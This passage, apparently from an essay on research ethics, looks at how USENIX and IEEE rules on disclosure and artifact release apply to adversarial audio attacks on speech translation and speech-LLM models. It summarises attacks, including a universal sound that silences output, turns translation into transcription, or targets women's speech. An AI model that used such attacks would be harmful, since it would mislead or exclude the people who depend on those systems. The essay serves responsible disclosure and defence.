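| The speaker | A listener blames them for an insult | Keep the working tunes private at first | Someone else computes a new tune |
| The listener | They act on a false translation | Publish advice for deployers | Many deployers never read it |
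| NVIDIA | Bad publicity and the cost of a response | Report privately before publishing | The weakness may have no full fix |
| People present at a room test | They hear a false translation without having agreed to the test | Ask everyone first | Little, if everyone agrees |
| The research team | Junior members have to work with abusive phrases | Use neutral target sentences | Little |

USENIX treats a violation of someone's rights as a harm even when nobody loses anything tangible, so the room test belongs in the table. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that ethics discussions in security research often fall short because authors don't realise what their work could lead to. Listing who could be affected might help a team that has thought only about Meta remember the patient whose doctor relies on the translation.

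USENIX also warned authors not to assume that the ethics of a similar earlier paper apply to their own. A later team therefore couldn't defend a one-sentence disclosure statement by citing the untranslation paper.

For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one, and it refers authors to the 2026 guidelines for examples and methods. It expects established kinds of research to need only limited ethical analysis. Authors could argue that gradient-based attacks qualify, since researchers have published them against speech recognisers for years. But a new universal adversarial sound that anyone can play from a phone seems to deserve a full ethical discussion. Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper and can reject one on those grounds.

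### Whether the disclosure rule covers adversarial audio

The USENIX guidelines refer to vulnerabilities, and companies disagree about whether an adversarial recording is one. The 2026 call lists adversarial examples among the attacks that suit the conference, but USENIX wants papers on robustness to have a clear security purpose and an adversary who deliberately affects the system. Authors also have to describe the attacker and how practical the attack is. A team that persuades reviewers that its recording is a realistic threat will find it hard to argue that it had nothing to report to Meta.

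USENIX favours reporting a vulnerability to the developer first, and warns in its 2026 guidelines that publishing before telling the responsible party can expose people to harm. When a vulnerability is widespread or many organisations have to cooperate, it may be best for authors to report it through a coordinator such as CISA, either instead of or as well as contacting the affected parties. Authors who want to publish immediately have to convince the reviewers that doing so is better for users.

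The rule requires authors to report privately before they submit, but it doesn't set a minimum period between the report and publication. The conference calendar usually creates one. Under the 2027 schedule, authors who report and submit on 26 January give the developer 197 days before the proceedings appear on 11 August. Authors who submitted on 25 August 2026 can expect publication after the final-paper deadline of 14 January, at least 142 days after submission, and can ask USENIX to hold an accepted paper until August. Both periods are longer than the 120 days that Project Zero allows when a patch arrives at the last moment.

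A preprint can remove that notice, because USENIX lets authors post one while the paper is under review. A team could write to NVIDIA in the morning, submit the paper at noon and put it online in the evening. Reviewers might object, but the team would have told the developer before submitting.

### Reviewing an attack without releasing it

USENIX introduced its open-science policy in 2025. For 2026, authors had to supply their artifacts (code, data and anything else needed to check the paper) at submission. Under the 2026 call for artifacts, USENIX would reject even an accepted paper if its authors didn't share their artifacts and had no satisfactory reason. The release must be public and permanent, according to the *Ethics and open science policy* on secartifacts, the site that publishes the procedures for artifact evaluation.

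Checking an attack paper's results requires carrying out the attack. Wu and colleagues' guide for evaluators lists three claims to confirm, including one about the universal sound. Testing that claim leaves the evaluator with a working sound saved in a folder.

The guide's section on security, privacy and ethical concerns says that the code poses no risk to the evaluators' own systems and advises them to handle the generated examples responsibly. This protects the person running the program but offers little to a speaker whose translation someone else disrupts with those examples. The guide follows a standard template, so the authors may simply have answered the question as they understood it.

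The 2026 rules let authors withhold artifacts to prevent misuse of an attack before defences were in place, as long as they explained this in the paper. For adversarial audio, this exception has no clear end, because no known defence reliably restores the right translation.

USENIX's 2026 wording also made acceptance conditional on keeping public any artifact that authors gave reviewers at submission. A team that wanted reviewers to test the universal sound privately therefore risked having to publish it. Withholding the sound from reviewers too was safer, but it left them less able to check the paper.

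For 2027, USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to make an artifact public, but asks authors to submit it for review anyway if they can. Committee members must keep submitted artifacts confidential. This arrangement is much better for speech attacks, because a team could now let reviewers run the training script and release only the code for attacking single recordings.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another leading conference, gives authors more time to tell the developer and doesn't require artifacts. For 2027, it recommends disclosure before submission but requires it only by the deadline for the rebuttal, the authors' written reply to the reviews. It also asks authors who develop new attacks to discuss in detail how others could use them for harm.

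| Rule | USENIX 2026 | USENIX 2027 | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics discussion | Compulsory appendix | Recommended appendix | Compulsory field on the submission form, then a section in the accepted paper |
| Telling the developer | On discovery, and before submission unless the authors justify a delay | No separate deadline; the call refers to the 2026 guidelines | By the rebuttal deadline, except in unusual cases |
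| Artifacts | Due with the paper, then public, unless the authors justify an exception | Due within three days of the paper; authors can ask to keep some private | Strongly encouraged |

### What reviewers can check

When a paper says only that its authors shared their findings with Meta, reviewers can't ask Meta what it received or when, because they have to keep submissions confidential.

Anonymous review makes it harder for authors to prove that they disclosed a vulnerability, because an email to Meta would normally reveal who wrote the paper. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy bars full CVE identifiers from submissions because they could identify the authors. If reviewers ask during the rebuttal, authors can answer with a redacted copy of the email, or they could show the original to the programme chairs, who don't need to pass on the names.

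A CVE number would be poor evidence that a paper is important. Koch and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers sometimes mistake one for a sign of important work, and they worry that broader disclosure duties could lead reviewers to reward whatever is easy to report. NVIDIA opposes CVE numbers for models in nearly all cases, so a good paper about its Canary model may never have one.

USENIX checks the release of code much more strictly than the report to the developer. Its artifact committee confirms that the promised files are publicly available before the final paper is due, and according to secartifacts' *Submission instructions*, a paper that fails this check loses its acceptance. For the report, reviewers mostly rely on what the authors tell them. Asking for a dated acknowledgement, or for proof of sending if the company never replied, would take far less work than testing a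 program.

### Three papers on audio attacks

Researchers also publish audio attacks outside security conferences. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier universal attacks published at Interspeech, a speech conference, and at an IEEE workshop on spoken language technology. The rules of the two security symposiums don't apply to papers at these venues.

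Ma and colleagues at the University of Cambridge attacked two models that connect a speech encoder to a large language model. They put the same 3.2-second sound before every recording. On Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, one such sound suppressed all output for 99.9% of the test recordings. On IBM's Granite-Speech, a sound computed for that model did so for 98.5% when the model chose the most likely token at each step, but for only 46% when it kept five candidate transcriptions.

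Another of the researchers' sounds has much the same effect as the untranslation attack. When they asked Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French, the sound made it transcribe the English instead. A language detector gave the output an average 96% probability of being English, compared with 17.5% without the sound. The sound worked equally well when they asked for a Chinese translation, although they had computed it using only the French request.

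The team also made sounds that affect some speakers more than others. One silenced 92.2% of the recordings of women and 14.7% of the recordings of men. In their "Risks and Ethics" section, Ma and colleagues warn that an attacker could use such sounds to deny particular groups equal access to a service, and call for more robust models. The section identifies the people at risk well but doesn't mention reporting the vulnerability to Alibaba or IBM.

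The table sets this section beside what the two papers on Seamless disclose.

| Paper | Models attacked | Developer notified | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Seamless | Meta | Not given | Not given |
| Liu and colleagues, March 2025 version | Seamless and Canary | None named | Not given | Not given |
| Ma and colleagues, ethics section | Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech | None named | Not given | Not given |

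Three papers are too few to show what most audio researchers do, and any of these teams may have had contact with a developer that they didn't describe.

### A disclosure statement that others can check

The missing details would fit in one paragraph. The following statement is fictitious and continues the earlier example of a report about ExampleSpeech 2B.

> The authors reported the attack on ExampleSpeech 2B, version 1.1, through the developer's security form on 10 November 2026 (case 4417). They sent the sound, the test script and the results of every trial. The developer replied on 12 November and reproduced the attack on 1 December. On 20 January 2027 it published instructions for deployers and said it had no plans to retrain the model. The authors published the paper and the sound on 19 February. That day, the weights file on the download page still had the SHA-256 fingerprint of the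 file they had attacked. They did not contact the makers of two captioning apps that credit the model. They will release the code for computing new sounds on 10 March.

Readers can work out from the statement that the developer had 101 days' notice. Anyone can look up the instructions and compare the fingerprint of the weights. The developer can confirm the case number, or object publicly if the dates are wrong. The authors also admit in the statement that they didn't warn the captioning companies, so critics can ask why.

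In the version for anonymous review, the authors could leave out the case number and restore it after acceptance. Some developers may ask them to keep the correspondence private, but the authors can still give the dates and say that the developer asked for this. If the developer never answered, the statement should say which channel the authors used and when they last tried, so that readers don't assume they never reported the vulnerability.
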